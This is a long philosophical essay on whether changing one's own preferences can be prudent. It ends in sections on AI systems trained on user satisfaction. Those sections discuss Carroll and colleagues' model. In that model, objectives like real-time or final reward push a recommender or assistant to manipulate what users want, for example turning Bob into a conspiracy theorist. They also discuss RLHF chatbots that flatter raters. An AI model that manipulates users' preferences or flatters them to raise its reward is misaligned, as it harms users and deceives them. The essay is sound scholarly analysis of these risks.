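Steven's drugs allow a cleaner comparison than any of these examples because both would change his preferences in the same artificial way. Drug C is still better, so the result must matter even when the method is the same. To test whether the method matters too, suppose he could come to like the cold by taking long walks through a Fargo winter. If the walks were tedious and did him no other good, it would be hard to see why walking would be more prudent than taking a drug with the same effect. So people who object to Faith's pill but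 not to Steven's can't be objecting to pills as such. The obvious difference is that Steven has no preference about the weather to lose, while Faith would lose an ambition she has had for years.

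## Explaining the verdict on the pill, or giving it up

Steven loses nothing by taking Drug C, whereas Faith's pill would take away one of her ambitions. If losing it would leave her worse off, claim 2 is false, and taking the pill is a mistake under the ordinary rule that prudence means seeking the greatest well-being. We would then not need a new theory of prudential reasons. But it isn't obvious how she would be worse off, since the pill would give her a satisfied preference just as strong as the old one.

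### Whether some aims are worth more than others

Arneson thought our unease about swapping tastes rests on an assumption that some aims are worth more than others. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts one of his examples, in which a pill would make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If philosophy and a good marriage are worth more than these, the pill would make him worse off, however well his new life satisfied him. The same may be true of Faith, because going into space looks like the greater achievement.

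A theory of well-being can allow for this by multiplying the strength of each satisfied preference by the worth of its object, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Arneson's present attachments have a strength of 10 and their objects have a worth of 0.9, they contribute 9. A passion for television with a strength of 20 contributes only 4 if television has a worth of 0.2. *The Desire Machine* supports this weighting by comparing desire with other attitudes. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and a belief is fitting if it is true, so it would be surprising if desire had no standard of correctness. A follower of Hume would reply that desires, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything correctly or incorrectly. Yu also points out that someone who thinks only preferences matter to well-being can't use Arneson's diagnosis, because it relies on value that doesn't come from preferences.

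Dorsey replies by supposing that the two aims are equally valuable. For example, a medical student wants to be a cardiologist. She could become one, or she could take a pill that would make her want to be a neurologist instead. Few people think one specialism is a worthier aim than the other. If both have a worth of 0.9 and she would want each with a strength of 10, both options score 9. Anyone who still thinks the pill would be a mistake must have some other reason.

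A defender of the weighting could say that worth varies from person to person. *The Desire Machine* allows this, and gives the example of dog food, which is fitting for a dog to want but not for its owner. Perhaps space is a more fitting ambition for Faith than for most people, given her talents and training. But she is a highly regarded pilot, so flying aeroplanes suits her talents too. If space is more fitting for her only because she wants it so much, the pill will also change what is fitting for her.

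Arneson's diagnosis therefore explains the television and shuffleboard cases well, but it doesn't cover every case. How much it leaves unexplained depends on the reader's intuitions. A reader whose unease disappears when the choice is between cardiology and neurology has some evidence that Arneson was right.

### The complacency pill

In *Prudence*, Bricker considers whether a person who changes enough has survived to enjoy the result. His theory keeps the ordinary rule and judges each life a person could lead by the preferences she would have in that life. Let U(w, v) be the average rating of life v, based on the preferences she would have at each time in life w. She is ideally prudent in living w if and only if U(w, w) is at least as great as U(v, v) for every other life v she could have led.

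Bricker rejects comparing U(w, w) with U(w, v), which would judge every life by the person's actual preferences. He imagines a pill that turns a man into the willing slave of a wicked master and makes him prefer whatever happens to anything else that could have happened. Suppose the man rates his miserable life at −5 and every alternative at −8. By that comparison, he would be ideally prudent, even though he could have had a life he would have rated at 6.

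On Bricker's theory, a change of preference can be prudent. A would-be philosopher has only one job offer, in Wyoming, and will otherwise drive a taxi in New York. He dislikes the country and would keep disliking it if he stayed in the city. But if he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies, and he would be far more satisfied than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker thinks he should move.

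The theory doesn't quite imply that Faith's options tie, because it also counts unconditional past preferences. If she has had her ambition for 15 years and has 35 years left to live, the pilot's life averages 7 and the astronaut's averages 10. If her ambition began today, the options do tie.

The theory has much more trouble with a pill that makes a person completely satisfied with his circumstances, whatever they are. Most people would refuse this complacency pill with some disgust, but the theory seems to recommend it to anyone whose life would otherwise be less than perfectly satisfying. Bricker considers letting the person's possible selves judge one another's lives as well as their own, since most of them would despise the complacent one. He rejects this because the possible selves are poor judges, since every mistake the person could have made is one that some possible self did make.

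He suggests instead that the complacent person might not be him. A sharp enough break in someone's preferences is "tantamount to death". Taking the pill would therefore resemble suicide and would be prudent only if every other future were worse than not existing.

This can't be what is wrong with Faith's pill. She would wake up with the same memories, skills, friends and job, but a different ambition. People give up on careers all the time without anyone thinking they have died. St. Jules makes a similar point about love in the essay on replaceability. Love can be among the most important things in a person's life, but nobody becomes a completely different person by falling in or out of it.

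Bricker suspects that identity comes in degrees, which might let a small change count for a little. Suppose we multiply the score of the life after a change by c, the degree to which the later person is still the earlier one. The table uses invented figures and leaves out past preferences.

| Change | Score without the change | Score with it | Degree of identity, c | Adjusted score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
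| Complacency pill | 5 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Moving to Wyoming | 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Faith's pill | 10 | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

With these figures, the method gives the answer most people want in all three cases, but it protects Faith's ambition only slightly. A new preference of strength 11 would have an adjusted score of 10.45, and prudence would favour the pill.

Multiplying by c also shrinks harms. Suppose Faith will be miserable whatever she does, with a score of −10. She could take a second pill that changed her character so much that c fell to 0.3, but relieved none of her misery. Her score would rise to −3, so taking the pill would count as prudent. That can't be right if she will feel all of the misery.

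One could protect the ambition better by lowering c to 0.7, on the grounds that wanting to be an astronaut is a large part of who Faith is. But that is a claim about what sort of person she wants to be, rather than whether she would survive the pill, and a preference theory can count that preference directly.

### The desires Faith's story leaves out

Yu argues that Faith's options tie only because the story mentions so few of her desires. Readers imagine themselves in her position and assume she wants what they would want. These desires are "hidden" in that readers easily overlook them. Faith can have them without thinking about them, since on most accounts a person can want something just by being disposed to pursue it or to be attracted by the idea of it.

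Yu thinks she probably wants to keep the desires that make her who she is. A lifelong Boston Red Sox fan, for example, wants the team to win and also wants to go on caring whether it does. But we don't want to keep every desire, and few people would mind losing a craving for potato chips.

Faith may also not want her mind changed artificially. Someone who has come to love classical music because her friends play it won't be troubled by the change, but she might be if she learned that a drug had caused it. Yu adds that most people with a mental illness would probably prefer talk therapy to an equally effective pill without side effects. This claim is less obvious, because plenty of people would take the pill to save time.

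Finally, Faith may want a meaningful life. Yu adopts Antti Kauppinen's account, on which a life is meaningful if it is fitting for the person to be proud of it and for others to admire it. This is the case, for example, when someone sets goals, works towards them and achieves them. If Faith works for years to become an astronaut and gives up at the last minute for no apparent reason, her life will be less meaningful by this standard.

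Any one of these desires would break the tie. In Yu's illustration, Faith's desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5, and so does the desire that the pill would replace it with. Faith also has one hidden desire, to keep her ambition, with a strength of 3. An objector might say that the pill could produce a counter-desire too, in this case a desire to be rid of the ambition.

| What the pill produces | Sitting the tests | Taking the pill |
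|---|---|---|
| A desire to be a pilot | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| The same, with a counter-desire of strength 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| The same, with a counter-desire of strength 6 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

The counter-desire has to be twice as strong as the hidden desire to restore the tie. An equally strong one would only make up for the frustration of the hidden desire, while the tests would have satisfied that desire and added 3.

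Yu accepts that prudence is neutral in the last case and regards this as a minor problem for his view. He suggests that Faith might still have a reason of self-respect to take her commitments seriously. That would affect what she ought to do all things considered, but it wouldn't make taking the pill imprudent. He also accepts that prudence would be neutral if Faith had no hidden desires, and would favour the pill if she wanted to lose the desires that are central to her identity.

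So Yu concedes the principle but disputes how often it applies. His theory protects Faith's ambition only up to a point, as Pettigrew's average did. If the counter-desire had a strength of 7, the pill would score 9 and prudence would require her to take it. The pill would also score 9 without any counter-desire if the desire to be a pilot had a strength of 12, since 12 − 3 = 9.

On a concurrentist theory, the tie may return sooner than Yu's figures suggest. The pill removes Faith's desire to be an astronaut, so that desire never counts as frustrated. But Yu's figures still subtract 3 for her hidden desire to keep it. If the pill removed that desire too, an equally strong replacement would be enough, because 5 + 3 = 8. The replacement could be a desire to keep wanting to be a pilot, rather than something as strange as a desire to have lost an ambition. Faith would naturally have this desire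 once being a pilot was central to her identity, and it would be satisfied. Yu could reply that, at the moment she swallows the pill, Faith still wants not to change her mind artificially. But if longer frustrations matter more, a moment's frustration will hardly count against 35 years of satisfaction.

Yu supports neutrality in the stripped-down case with the example of a small child who wants chocolate ice cream. She can either have it, or swap that desire for an equally strong desire for vanilla and have vanilla. It doesn't seem to matter which she does, and Yu thinks a Faith without hidden desires would be in the same position. But the child probably wants ice cream because it tastes nice. If so, either flavour would satisfy her underlying desire. Faith, by contrast, doesn't want to go into space as a means to something that flying aeroplanes would give her just as well.

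Dorsey might say that the child has no preference of the kind that matters. In a note to *Preferences and Prudential Reasons*, he says that if someone doesn't care whether she satisfies a preference or takes a pill to change it, the preference doesn't genuinely represent her values. His view is quite close to Yu's, since both expect a person to care about keeping an ambition that matters to her. Yu, however, includes the desire to keep the ambition in the person's welfare score, where a strong enough new preference can outweigh it, which Dorsey doesn't allow.

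### Accepting the tie

Heathwood gives up claim 4 and accepts the tie. Bricker reached a similar view in 1980, writing that prudence directs us both to make the world fit our preferences and to make our preferences fit the world. Faith can still sit the tests without making a mistake, because if the options tie, she may do as she likes, and she would like to go into space.

Heathwood explains why taking the pill seems a mistake by pointing to three distorting factors in the story. First, most of us dislike the idea of a mind-altering pill determining what we think about a major life choice. Second, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and some philosophers think that past desires give people reasons. Third, being an astronaut seems a greater achievement than being a pilot, even though the puzzle is supposed to arise for theories that don't recognise objective value of that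 kind.

Dorsey can say that he has already dealt with two of these factors, because he thinks the pill is a mistake even if Faith has only just acquired her ambition and even if the two careers are equally valuable. But a feature of a story can still influence our judgement after we stipulate that it doesn't matter. Heathwood's example of Riesen and his house removes all three factors from the story, but much less is at stake in it. If it doesn't matter whether Riesen keeps thinking until he prefers grey, this may just be because the colour of a house isn't very important.

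The medical student's case tests this with more at stake. Suppose she realised this morning that she passionately wants to be a cardiologist. She knows that if she spends next month on a neurology ward, she will come to want to be a neurologist just as much, and will become one. It would be strange to call the month on the ward imprudent. Yet if we replace it with a pill that has the same effect, some of the unease returns. This suggests that the pill itself causes much of the reaction to Faith's case. The test is imperfect because people learn things on wards, and it may be hard to imagine the student changing her mind without having learned something about neurology.

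Even if the pill is what bothers people, that doesn't prove Faith would be equally well off if she took it. If she too would hate to have a drug alter her mind, then on Yu's view taking it would make her worse off, and readers are right to object. Heathwood's explanation works best if Faith wouldn't mind the drug. The two accounts are compatible, since taking the pill and sitting the tests could be equally prudent for her in that case, even if sitting the tests would be more prudent for almost any real person in her position.

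The tie is therefore not very hard to accept. The rule behind it is harder to accept, because it also applies when the new preferences would be better satisfied than the old. If well-being is just the satisfaction of preferences, a person with a good life should give it up for the complacency pill whenever her new preferences would be better satisfied. She could avoid this conclusion by holding that some aims are worth more than others, but then her theory would no longer be purely subjective.

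Anyone who rejects neutrality but agrees that Faith would be equally well off must give up the rule itself, and Heathwood suggests that readers who shared the intuition about Faith may prefer to drop that intuition. Dorsey's way of avoiding neutrality also makes it hard for him to explain why Steven should take Drug C. The intuition about one pilot seems too weak to justify accepting these problems, particularly since it weakens in similar cases. People's disgust at the complacency pill is stronger evidence, but it counts at least as much against the preference theory as against the rule.

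### Changing what someone else cares about

In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules changes Arneson's example so that the new life is respectable. The pill would make Arneson want only to learn about the world. He would abandon his present attachments, live modestly and happily read about science all day, and his already good life would go even better by any measure of satisfaction. St. Jules stipulates that the gain would exceed the harm of frustrating his old desires, so no one can solve the problem by appealing to hidden desires.

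If a more satisfied life is always better for a person, then the pill would be better for Arneson even if he didn't want it. St. Jules argues that most utilitarians would also have to accept that, in principle, they should force Arneson to take it if he refused and nobody else would be affected. His attachments would be replaceable, much as utilitarianism seems to make people replaceable when killing one person would make room for a happier one.

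St. Jules rejects the first step as well as the second. According to St. Jules, the pill would be worse for Arneson because it would be worse by the attitudes he has now or would later have without it. This is a version of the reactive view that Dietz describes. St. Jules connects it with the "Platinum Rule", the rule that we should treat others as they would have us treat them.

A utilitarian might say that people are often wrong about what is good for them, as when a child refuses to see the dentist. St. Jules answers that the child is neglecting attitudes he will have anyway, such as hating toothache. Arneson will have the attitudes that favour the pill only if he takes it, so he neglects nothing by leaving them out. This argument is Dorsey's choice-independence condition applied by an outsider, and it has the same difficulty with patients like Steven.

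Someone could also accept that the pill would be better for Arneson but deny that anyone may force it on him. St. Jules finds it odd that a moral constraint should prevent us from doing, on a person's behalf, what is better for him. He adds that a constraint on what I may do to people gives me no reason to stop others from doing it. Neither objection seems decisive. Doctors respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment that would do him good, because the decision is his. If Arneson has the same authority over what he cares about, bystanders have a reason to protect that authority from others as well as to respect it themselves. All of this is compatible with neutrality about well-being, since the fact that two holidays might be equally good for a friend wouldn't entitle anyone to change her booking.

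St. Jules agrees that in practice there are indirect reasons against forcing anyone to take such a pill, because people who violate consent tend to do harm and lose the trust of others. These reasons don't settle whether the pill would be worse for Arneson. Saying that his two lives are too different to compare doesn't help either, since we would then have no reason to save him from the pill. St. Jules quotes Arneson's remark that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should be "neither glad nor sad, for the friend's sake".

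The most serious objection came from a commenter on the essay, who asked *when* the person's wishes are supposed to count. If we go by what he wants at the moment we act, we have to ignore changes of mind that we know are coming whatever we do. If we go by what he would want over his life if we did nothing, we get the strange result that we should say nothing when Arneson is about to eat the pill because he thinks it is a sweet, since he would spend the rest of his life glad that he had eaten it.

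St. Jules would warn him, and so would most people. But whether we warn him or keep quiet, he will later be glad that we did. So anyone who tries to decide by what he will later want faces the same circle as Faith. The obvious way out is to go by what he wants now, but this gives his present preferences the special status that caused trouble in the film-goer case.

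## AI systems that can change what their users want

St. Jules's bystander decides whether a pill should change someone else's attachments. Companies that run recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or posts a person sees next, face a similar decision about changes that happen more slowly. Such a system can find things a user already likes, or it can gradually give her tastes that are easier to satisfy. If its designers judge it only by whether users' preferences are satisfied, both count as success.

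*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a result that would have horrified her earlier self.

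Someone who accepts neutrality about Faith can still object to what happens to Alice, because the fact that a change would leave her equally well off doesn't give anyone else the right to make it. Faith knows what the pill does and decides for herself whether to take it. The assistant changes Alice's mind, perhaps without her ever noticing. It also pursues an objective that its makers chose, and Carroll and colleagues expect commercial pressure to conflict often with users' well-being.

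Resolute choice is difficult because people find it hard to stick to a plan once their wants have changed. An assistant that Alice couldn't switch off could help by carrying out her first request whatever she said later, just as Ulysses' crew kept him tied to the mast when he ordered them to release him. But its designers would have to decide whether to let Alice stop it once she wants fast food.

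### A model with changing preferences

Engineers often describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step. The system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total score. Since there is only one reward function, the model doesn't account for changes in what the user wants.

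Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds the user's cognitive state, θ, to the state of the world, s. θ includes everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R(θ, s, a, s′). The system's action, a, can change both θ and s, and the probability of moving to a new pair (s′, θ′) depends on s, θ and a.

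In this model the same event can have several scores, one for each state of mind θ the user might be in. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total score when every step is scored according to θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the user could reach. Faith's choice is normatively ambiguous because sitting the tests is best by the astronaut's preferences and taking the pill is best by the pilot's.

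Making θ part of the state and using a single reward function does not remove the ambiguity, because the modeller must still decide what score that function gives when θ changes. The obvious method is to score each step by the user's preferences at that step, but whether to do that is the question in dispute.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed them and has his original outlook if it left him alone. The system's actions score as follows under each of his two sets of preferences.

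| Bob's preferences | The system leaves him alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| As a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designers add up the score Bob would give each step at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Over n steps, leaving him alone scores 10n. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 at the first step, while he still has his original outlook, and 100 at each later step, for a total of −100 + 100(n − 1), or 100n − 200.

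Leaving Bob alone scores 20 over two steps, 30 over three and 100 over ten, while influencing him scores 0, 100 and 800. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist therefore scores higher over any horizon longer than two steps, even though he strongly objects at the start.

This is the concurrentist comparison from the pill case, repeated at every step. Bob's situation is like taking a pill that, after a moment of frustration, replaces one preference with a much stronger one. A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob is better off if the numbers are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can compare the scores of his two selves and add them together, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

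Bob's original self might also have given too low a figure. If he understood that the influence would last ten steps, he could report a loss of more than 800 for the first step, which would stop the system from influencing him. But the later Bob could then raise his own figures to reverse that result, and the two could keep outbidding each other without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

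They also construct a case in which both selves want the system to leave the user alone. A step in which it leaves her alone is worth 5 by her original preferences and 25 by her influenced ones. A step in which it influences her is worth 0 by her original preferences and 20 by her influenced ones. Leaving her alone for all ten steps earns 50 in real-time reward. The policy that maximizes this reward influences her for nine steps and leaves her alone on the tenth, which earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

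I find this case harder to dismiss than Bob's, because the objective goes against a judgment that both selves share. A defender could still reply that the two selves judged only the system's actions, not whether it would be better to have the later self's stronger feelings. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't explicitly evaluate a change from one reward function to another, so these functions leave out much of what Yu meant by hidden desires.

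### Locking preferences in

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he is not yet a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 100 and influencing him scores −1,000. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, influencing him scores 1,000 and leaving him alone scores −1,000. If he then recovered by chance, the highest-scoring policy would be to draw him back in, even though he would no longer want that. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

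Developers could build a system that changes what its users want without meaning to. Suppose they first learn what Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, approves of, and then train the chatbot to earn his approval over long conversations. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at first, training would reward the chatbot for encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months what he approves of might not help, because by then he might sincerely ask for more of the same.

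Carroll and colleagues regard this objective as broadly equivalent to Parfit's present-aim theory, possibly with the system making a new plan at each step. The new plans matter because, on the present-aim theory, a person's reasons change when her aims do. A system that replanned from Bob's current preferences would stop influencing him as soon as he recovered, but would keep influencing him for as long as he remained a conspiracy theorist.

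Acting on a user's initial preferences doesn't always preserve them either. In a case adapted from Parfit's poet, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he would come to dislike the life of a poet. An assistant that scored everything by his ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, though each step would be worth −10 by the preferences he would then have. He would be much like MacIntosh's neighbour, who gets his marbles and then wishes he had none.

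### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The last column of the table gives the closest answer to Faith's problem for each objective, though the matches are loose.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob over ten steps | Closest answer for Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Influence him | Judge each life by the preferences she has in it |
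| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Influence him | Judge by her preferences after the change |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leave him alone | Judge by her present preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Exclude preferences that the choice would create |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, provided the system doesn't alter their course | Leave him alone | The same exclusion, as a limit on what one may do |
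| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Present preferences without foresight |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Idealised preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could have, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Preferences of all times, without averaging |

The final reward objective gives the system the strongest incentive to influence users. Even over a single step, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 100, because he will be a conspiracy theorist when he looks back, while leaving him alone scores 10. The objective has some appeal because people often judge things better in retrospect, but it lets the system change the preferences it will be judged by.

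Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Because raters choose after reading the answers, they can prefer one because it flatters them or hides information. That may help explain why chatbots tell people what they want to hear, although the analogy treats a change in a reader's opinion of one answer as a change of preference.

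Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both use the preferences the user would have had without the system. Natural shifts reward uses them only for scoring, so the system may still change what the user wants. In Derek's case, it would push him into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the system. Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that alters the course of the user's preferences. This protects Derek, but in most of the paper's examples it leaves the system unable to do anything.

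Myopic reward is supposed to remove the incentive to change what users want by making the system ignore the future. In Bob's case, it works only while he has his original outlook. It also fails with clickbait, which gets a better response immediately but leaves people disillusioned with later recommendations. A longer horizon would take that disillusionment into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also allows the system to be rewarded for slower kinds of influence.

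Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about maximizing real-time reward in deterministic problems where the user can change once and never change back. If the average reward per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy over a long enough horizon will change the user. They define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing, so the result also covers changes that happen as a side effect.

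A system can optimise for long-term results even if it appears to choose one item at a time. Suppose it predicts how long a user will keep watching after each possible video and shows her the one with the highest prediction. Its developers then retrain it on the results and repeat the process. If the predictions become accurate enough and conditions stay stable, this procedure arrives at the policy that maximises viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube optimised the length of viewing sessions in this way in 2016.

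Privileged reward works if the designer picks the right preferences, but picking them is difficult. Even the right preferences may favour influence that causes a person to lose them, as Derek's ambition does.

Pettigrew's weighted average is not among the eight, but we can apply it to Bob. Suppose his original preferences get weight w and those he has at each step get 1 − w. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 100 whatever the weights, and influencing him scores −1,000w + 800(1 − w). Influencing him scores higher if w is below about 0.39, a threshold that rises towards 0.45 as the horizon grows. So the average can protect Bob from influence if his original preferences get nearly half the weight, but they would need more weight if the influence produced stronger preferences.

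### The same numbers with a different story

Our reaction to Bob's case can reverse when the story changes. In another version, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

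These are Bob's numbers. The actions have the same effects too, so any rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no such rule can be right about both. (Some readers will think that it should leave Diana alone as well, since she has asked it to.)

Carroll and colleagues concede that this argument depends partly on how little the model includes. A fuller model might include the fact that Bob has acquired false beliefs or that Diana made a resolution last week. They doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information, especially as scores. This supports the suspicion, raised by Faith's case, that people who object to one change and welcome another may be responding to whether the new aim is worthwhile, how the change came about, or whether the person wanted to change. The strength of satisfied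 preferences doesn't capture any of these.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a related criticism of models that represent people only by their preferences. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in such a model whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. If her preferences later change, the model doesn't show whether she has reconsidered what matters or someone has manipulated her. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences for addiction or missing information, but Edelman and colleagues point out that deciding what needs correcting requires a judgement that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

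Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would represent why a person cares about something and how her values support one another. An assistant might then recognise that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, and has little interest in living as long as possible. They admit that this work is still mostly theoretical. The approach would also lose some of the preference theory's appeal, because somebody has to decide what can count as a value.

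### Changes that every self accepts

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between the sets of preferences a person could have. It allows only policies that are at least as good as the system doing nothing, according to every set. From these, it selects one that can't be improved according to one set without becoming worse according to another.

One possible rule allows an AI system to influence a user only if the user's present and possible future selves would all prefer the result to no influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. The cook and the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would think staying undecided is worst, as Taylor does now. Under this rule, the system may encourage either career.

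The idea generalises a test that Pettigrew proposed for nudges, the small changes that governments and companies make to steer people's choices. Paul and Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated her judgement, so his test requires her agreement both before and after the nudge.

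ParetoUD would stop anyone from slipping Faith the pill, because her present self would object. But in Bob's and Diana's cases it permits only inaction. A single possible self with eccentric preferences can block a change that all the others want, and adding more possible selves generally makes a veto more likely.

The case of Steven, whose two antidepressants differ only in which weather they make him like, shows a different weakness. A cold-loving Steven would give life in Fargo the same score whichever drug he had taken, because the weather there is the same, and so would a warmth-loving Steven. No fixed set of preferences about the weather favours Drug C over the other drug, so ParetoUD can't choose between them. Initial reward and natural shifts reward can't either, since an untreated Steven doesn't care about the weather. Constrained real-time reward would forbid both drugs, because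 both change what he wants.

Of the eight objectives, only real-time reward and final reward favour Drug C, because they score his life by preferences that the drug creates. They are also the only two that favour converting Bob. A designer can't get the right answer in both cases by always counting created preferences or by never counting them.

### Whether a baseline can replace the choice-independence condition

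Natural shifts reward resembles Dorsey's choice-independence condition, since both are meant to stop an act from gaining support from preferences it creates. Dorsey counts only the preferences a person would have whichever option she took, whereas natural shifts reward counts all the preferences she would have if the system did nothing.

The difference matters in the example of the air base by the sea. There, the choice-independence condition left out the future years of Faith's ambition, so the sea won by 200 to 150. If we use the preferences she would have had without the pill, the ambition lasts for all 50 years and wins by 500 to 200, so inventing a way to remove an ambition no longer makes that ambition count for less.

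But a baseline depends heavily on what would have happened anyway. Suppose someone has already put the drug in Faith's drinking water, and an AI assistant is deciding whether to warn her. If it does nothing, she will spend the next 35 years as a contented pilot, so the baseline consists mostly of the pilot's preferences and favours silence. The choice-independence condition favours a warning, because it excludes the pilot's preferences, which depend on what the assistant does. St. Jules's critic found the same problem in the case of a man about to eat a pill he thinks is a sweet.

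Doing nothing is also hard to define for a recommender, because it has to show the user something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option in their clickbait example, but call this somewhat arbitrary. Without one platform, a user's tastes might depend on what another platform showed her. The baseline is even less clear when Faith decides on her own, because declining to choose is one of her choices.

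In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form many preferences through interaction. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, and argue that all four can change. Asking about a preference can help form it. People view a medical treatment more favourably when its results are described in terms of survival rather than deaths, and the preferences they express depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options.

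If so, an assistant may affect what a user wants merely by asking her. This is like Heathwood's example of Riesen and his house, but with an assistant involved. If Riesen will come to prefer grey after an assistant asks him to think again, neither his first answer nor his second is obviously the natural one.

Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to measure and govern a system's influence over time. They propose that changes in a person's values should remain coherent and well informed, that she should be able to endorse them on reflection, and that manipulation should be limited. These requirements seem sensible and, unlike a ban on influence, allow for education and therapy. But measuring influence still requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the earlier problem with coherence remains, since people sometimes grow up by breaking with what they used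 to want.

### Wanting to want what the system offers

Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, looks for a standard in the user's second-order desires, her desires about which desires to have. Following Harry Frankfurt, he holds that a person is more authentic when she acts on desires she endorses on reflection. A lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, but wishes she had the courage to paint, is less authentic by this standard. He adds that authenticity also requires self-understanding, because the lawyer may first have to work out why she is unhappy.

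Recommender systems mostly learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people endorse. Étienne Brown quotes a simplified formula for ranking posts on social media. It multiplies the probability of a like by 1, of a comment by 3 and of a share by 10, adds 4 times the expected viewing time, and subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait.

Suppose a user regrets the time she spends on online arguments and wishes she cared more about practising the piano. The probabilities below are invented, and viewing time is on an arbitrary scale.

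| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Viewing time | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument she will regret joining | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| A piano lesson | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.55 |

The argument ranks first, although she would prefer to be someone who chose the lesson, and the formula does not include that preference. Étienne Brown thinks that such systems frustrate second-order desires in this way, but also that recommendations can help people understand themselves by prompting them to question who they are. He wants users to be able to control their recommendations and find out why they were made.

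This standard works well for compulsive scrolling, and it could support nudging Diana if she wants to be someone who exercises. It works less well for Bob once the system has converted him, because if he now wholeheartedly endorses his new outlook, he is acting on desires he wants to have. Pettigrew noted that such higher-order preferences often change along with the others. The conversion goes against the original Bob's second-order desires, but appealing to them means deciding that the earlier self has authority over the later one.

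Personalised chatbots will make this decision more often. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that chatbots should learn from each user individually, including from the user's reactions and edits. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of value lock-in and psychological manipulation, but thinks developers can manage them by limiting personalisation. A chatbot that constantly updated its picture of a user could treat changes it caused as her natural development, but without any updates it would risk locking in her old preferences.

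### Evidence of influence

Carroll and colleagues' theorem and examples show which policies would score best, but a real system may never find those policies. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues wrote that whether recommender systems in use had found harmful long-term forms of influence was still an open empirical question. They cited clickbait and flattering chatbots as cases that fit the theory, but a person can click on a misleading headline without coming to want anything new.

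There is better evidence that people's preferences can change. In the psychological research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often come to value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A system that influences people's choices could therefore change their weak preferences without persuading them of anything. This suggests that someone like Riesen, who had no view about paint, is easier to influence than someone like Faith.

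Other studies measure what people do. In one that Kanwal and Tran describe, researchers added simple automated agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged only particular pairs to cooperate, yet cooperation rose across the network. The participants may have come to care more about one another, or they may just have expected others to cooperate.

The same question arises about persuasion. If an AI system raised more money for a charity than human canvassers did, that would be strong evidence that it can influence what people do. But a donor might give more because she has learned that the charity is effective, because she feels pressured to give, or because she has come to care about its cause. Only the last would be a new preference like the one the pill gives Faith.

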